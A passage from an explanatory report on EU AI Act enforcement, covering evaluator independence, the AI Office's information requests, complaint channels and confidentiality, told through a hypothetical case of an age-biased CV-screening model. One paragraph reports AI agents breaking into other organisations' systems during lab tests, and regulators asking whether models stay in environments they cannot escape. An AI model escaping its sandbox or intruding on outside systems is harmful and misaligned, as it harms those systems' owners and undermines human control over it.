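Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources they share with a provider, any earlier evaluations they did for the Commission, and their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. These are factors to weigh, so a recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might leave few candidates, because many people who can evaluate frontier models have worked with the companies that make them. Accenture's paid work for Anthropic would clearly count against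 it. METR took no fee for its wider assessment of Anthropic, but its access agreements might still count as contracts.

The Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. The provider may give reasons for objecting to an expert but cannot veto the choice.

### Objections over secrecy and burden

Model providers have good reason to worry about this kind of access. Switching off access logs removes one of the main ways to discover a theft of weights, and stolen weights can't be recalled. An expert could also study M4's training code and join a competitor six months later. The Implementing Regulation sets no waiting period, although the expert would still have a duty of confidentiality.

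The Regulation partly answers the secrecy objection. The Commission must check an expert's security arrangements before the appointment and can end the appointment if those arrangements fail. It may switch off logging only to the extent necessary. A sensible compromise would be for the Commission to keep its own log of the inspection, which investigators could consult after a leak but the provider could not read during the tests. Inspectors could also work on the provider's machines whenever they don't need a copy of the weights. The objection therefore mainly concerns how to inspect, and it hardly applies when the Commission only wants to read a bias test.

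Compliance is also burdensome. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the first "simple" request was not as simple as its title suggested. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) acknowledges that the compliance burden has been heavier than expected, though mainly in reference to high-risk systems.

A provider that has kept its technical file up to date has already done much of the work of answering the AI Office, and it can ask for more time if it gives reasons. One answer to the AI Office could also spare the provider some of the questions that thousands of customers would otherwise ask separately, but only if customers learn something from the answer, which at present they usually don't.

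### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026 to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission did not name the companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

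More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said these went to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about:

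- how they protect models from theft by humans or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

Virkkunen added that not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. A customer can't tell whether a provider that received no request had satisfied the Commission or was still talking to it.

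The title "Simple request for information" echoes a term in EU competition law. Under that law, the Commission can fine a company that answers a simple request falsely, but it must adopt a binding decision before it can fine one that doesn't answer. Euractiv describes a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission would have to send a second request before fining a company that doesn't answer. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, states that refusing one request is enough for a fine. The wording of Article 101 supports Stan, because it lists failure to comply with a request under Article 91 as grounds for a fine and does not mention a second request. A cautious authority might still send a formal decision first, because the fine would then be harder to overturn in court.

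In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had reported that their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. They had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient.

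Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers argue that this exempts the incidents. But Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the exclusion would be harder to invoke for a model already on sale. Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, so the question will probably come up again.

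The dispute matters less for M4, which is on the market. The Act requires M4's provider to document how it trained and tested the model, even though that work took place before release. But none of the reported questions concerned discrimination or recruitment, and neither Constantin's report nor AFP's mentions a fine.

### How many people do the checking

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. The whole Office had 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). The Office can also draw on outside help. The Commission's press release, reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentions the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel and a new Lead Scientific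 Adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate.

For comparison, METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its study of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. If 36 people each worked 44 weeks a year and did nothing else, they would have 1,584 person-weeks, enough for fewer than 60 such studies. The AI Accountability Lab lists well over 100 models that have or need a training-data summary, so the unit could examine about half of them each year, on roughly one subject each. In practice, it also has to read documents, talk to providers and respond to incidents, so it will have to choose which models to examine. It will probably examine a model that might help someone build a weapon before one that might mark down job applicants for career breaks.

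### Who can complain, and at what cost

A complaint could influence that choice. The Commission offers three channels.

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downstream complaint, Article 89(2) | Providers of AI systems built on a general-purpose model | The model provider's duties under Articles 53 to 55 | No |
| General complaint tool, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises, but not Articles 53 to 55 | No |
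| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to AI providers or deployers | Violations within the AI Office's remit | Yes |

The software firm can complain through the downstream channel if it believes M4's documentation, copyright policy or training-data summary breaks the rules. Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm must show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons and, if possible, attach evidence. Its nightly test results, the completed Model Documentation Form and the provider's refusals would be useful evidence.

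The employer can't use this channel, because it only uses the CV-screening tool. The general complaint tool doesn't fit either, because the European Commission excludes complaints about a model provider's duties from it, and a national authority supervises the CV-screening tool. The employer can complain to that authority about the CV-screening tool, or ask the software firm to complain about M4. If the firm declines, the employer has no formal way to complain about M4's provider.

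The firm may well be reluctant to complain, because it has to give its name. The Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the company complained about can get access to the file to defend itself. Removing the firm's name might not hide its identity if the evidence consisted of scores from a recognisable recruitment product. The Commission also keeps the complainant's personal data for ten years after closing the file.

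The firm would then be in dispute with a supplier it can't easily replace. The provider might decline to renew the contract, or might answer the firm's questions more slowly, and the Commission's page on the channel describes no protection against either. A firm with a tested alternative to M4 can complain much more freely. Several of M4's customers could also complain at about the same time, so that none stood out.

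The whistleblower tool avoids this problem for individuals. An engineer at M4's provider who knows that the CV filter skipped half the files could report it anonymously, attach documents, and answer the Office's questions through a secure inbox. Having seen the filter fail, the engineer might also have better evidence than any customer, who sees only the scores. The Office would still have to confirm the report, but it would know which file to request under Article 91.

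A complaint doesn't entitle the firm to the answer. The firm receives a reference number, and the Office will say if the complaint falls outside its remit. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the firm's views before closing the proceedings without a decision against the provider. Under the Implementing Regulation, only the provider under investigation has access to the file.

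### When a national authority needs facts about the model

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, including the CV-screening tool. The Omnibus made an exception for systems developed by the same company or group as the model they use. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office has exclusive responsibility for these systems, though PPC Land notes that some areas remain with national authorities. If M4's provider sold its own CV-screening tool, the Office could examine the tool and the model together.

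The authority can demand the software firm's documentation and test data for its tool, but the firm can't hand over information about M4 that it never had. Article 75(3), as adopted in 2024, lets an authority send the AI Office a reasoned request if it can't complete its investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model, despite making all appropriate efforts to get it. The Office then enforces access to the information and passes on what it considers relevant within 30 days.

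Suppose several rejected applicants complain in 2028 that the tool discriminates by age. The authority asks the software firm for evidence, but the firm can offer only its own tests and an auditor's page with the age result blacked out. The authority then asks M4's provider for the missing result, and the provider refuses. The AI Office demands the result and sends it to the authority, which may discover that the provider knew in 2026 about an age gap.

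The procedure has some weaknesses. The authority must show that it tried other routes first, which takes time while the tool continues to rank people. The Office decides what is relevant, so the authority may see the main result but not the test CVs. Thirty days is short if the provider contests the request. The procedure will do little for recruitment tools before December 2027.

Many national authorities were not ready in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that by March only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, though the deadline had been August 2025. The postponement of the high-risk rules gives the others more time, and a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows national authorities to call on the Scientific Panel for support. An authority still has to know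 enough about language models to recognise what is missing from the software firm's file, or it will never send the request.

### What comes back to the employer

If the authority finds that the provider knew about the age gap, it may order the provider to correct the tool, and it would normally have to give the provider reasons. But the employer might learn only that a corrected version is available.

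Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code. Without that rule, providers would resist requests for information, and competitors could learn each other's secrets through inspections. But a confidential finding doesn't help the employer decide whether it can rely on the tool.

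The Commission could publish a notice stating which version of M4 the Office examined, which duty it checked, what access it had, and what it concluded. This would not give away secrets or let a competitor rebuild M4. The employer would learn more about M4's training data from a sentence such as "The Office examined the data-processing records for M4-June and found the public summary accurate" than from any document it can currently obtain.

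Publication also carries risks. Naming a company early in an investigation could damage it even if it had done nothing wrong, and describing an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. Providers might also volunteer less information if they expected it to be published. These are good reasons to wait until a case is closed and any weakness is repaired, but not to withhold the result permanently. The Implementing Regulation lets companies identify business secrets in the Commission's decisions, which suggests that the drafters expected some decisions to be published, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish any.

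For now, customers will learn most from measures that the Commission can't keep confidential, such as a restriction or a recall, but by then an employer may have been using the affected tool for years.

### Is silence a good sign?

The lack of AI Office action against M4's provider, which a vendor may point out, is weak evidence of compliance because the Office prefers to resolve problems privately. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls "technical compliance dialogues" the Commission's first tool of choice and says that it may use its formal powers if they prove insufficient. A provider may therefore be correcting a serious problem in private, and customers would see no public action either way.

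How much silence reveals depends on how likely a non-compliant provider is to face public action. Suppose the Office examines 30% of non-compliant providers in a given year, finds the problem in 60% of those cases, and takes public action in 30% of the cases where it finds one. The chance of public action is then:

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.30 ≈ 5%

If the software firm was 80% confident in M4's provider at the start of the year, and the Office never acts against compliant providers, its confidence after a quiet year should be:

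0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.95) ≈ 81%

If the chance of public action were 90%, a quiet year would be strong evidence, raising the firm's confidence to about 98%. But the chance is far lower with a unit of 36 people that handles most problems privately.

Developers were slow to start on training-data summaries, as Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* also describes, and this supports the same caution. The Commission could not yet fine developers for the delay, so the absence of fines did not show whether they were complying. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in its first months will affect whether providers treat the Code of Practice as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture.

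A decision to close a case would be better evidence if the Commission published it and said what it had checked. The decision could still be wrong, and the Commission can reopen a case if the provider's information turns out to be incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

The software firm has meanwhile run its pairs of CVs that differ only in graduation dates. Most pairs get the same score, but when the scores differ, the older applicant's is usually lower. The firm changes its prompt to tell the model to ignore dates, which removes most of the gap. It again asks M4's provider for the redacted age result, but the provider refuses. The firm checks that a second model could take over if necessary, then files a complaint under its own name, arguing that the documentation fails to explain one of M4's known limitations. When the employer asks what the AI Office has found, the firm can give it only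 the reference number.
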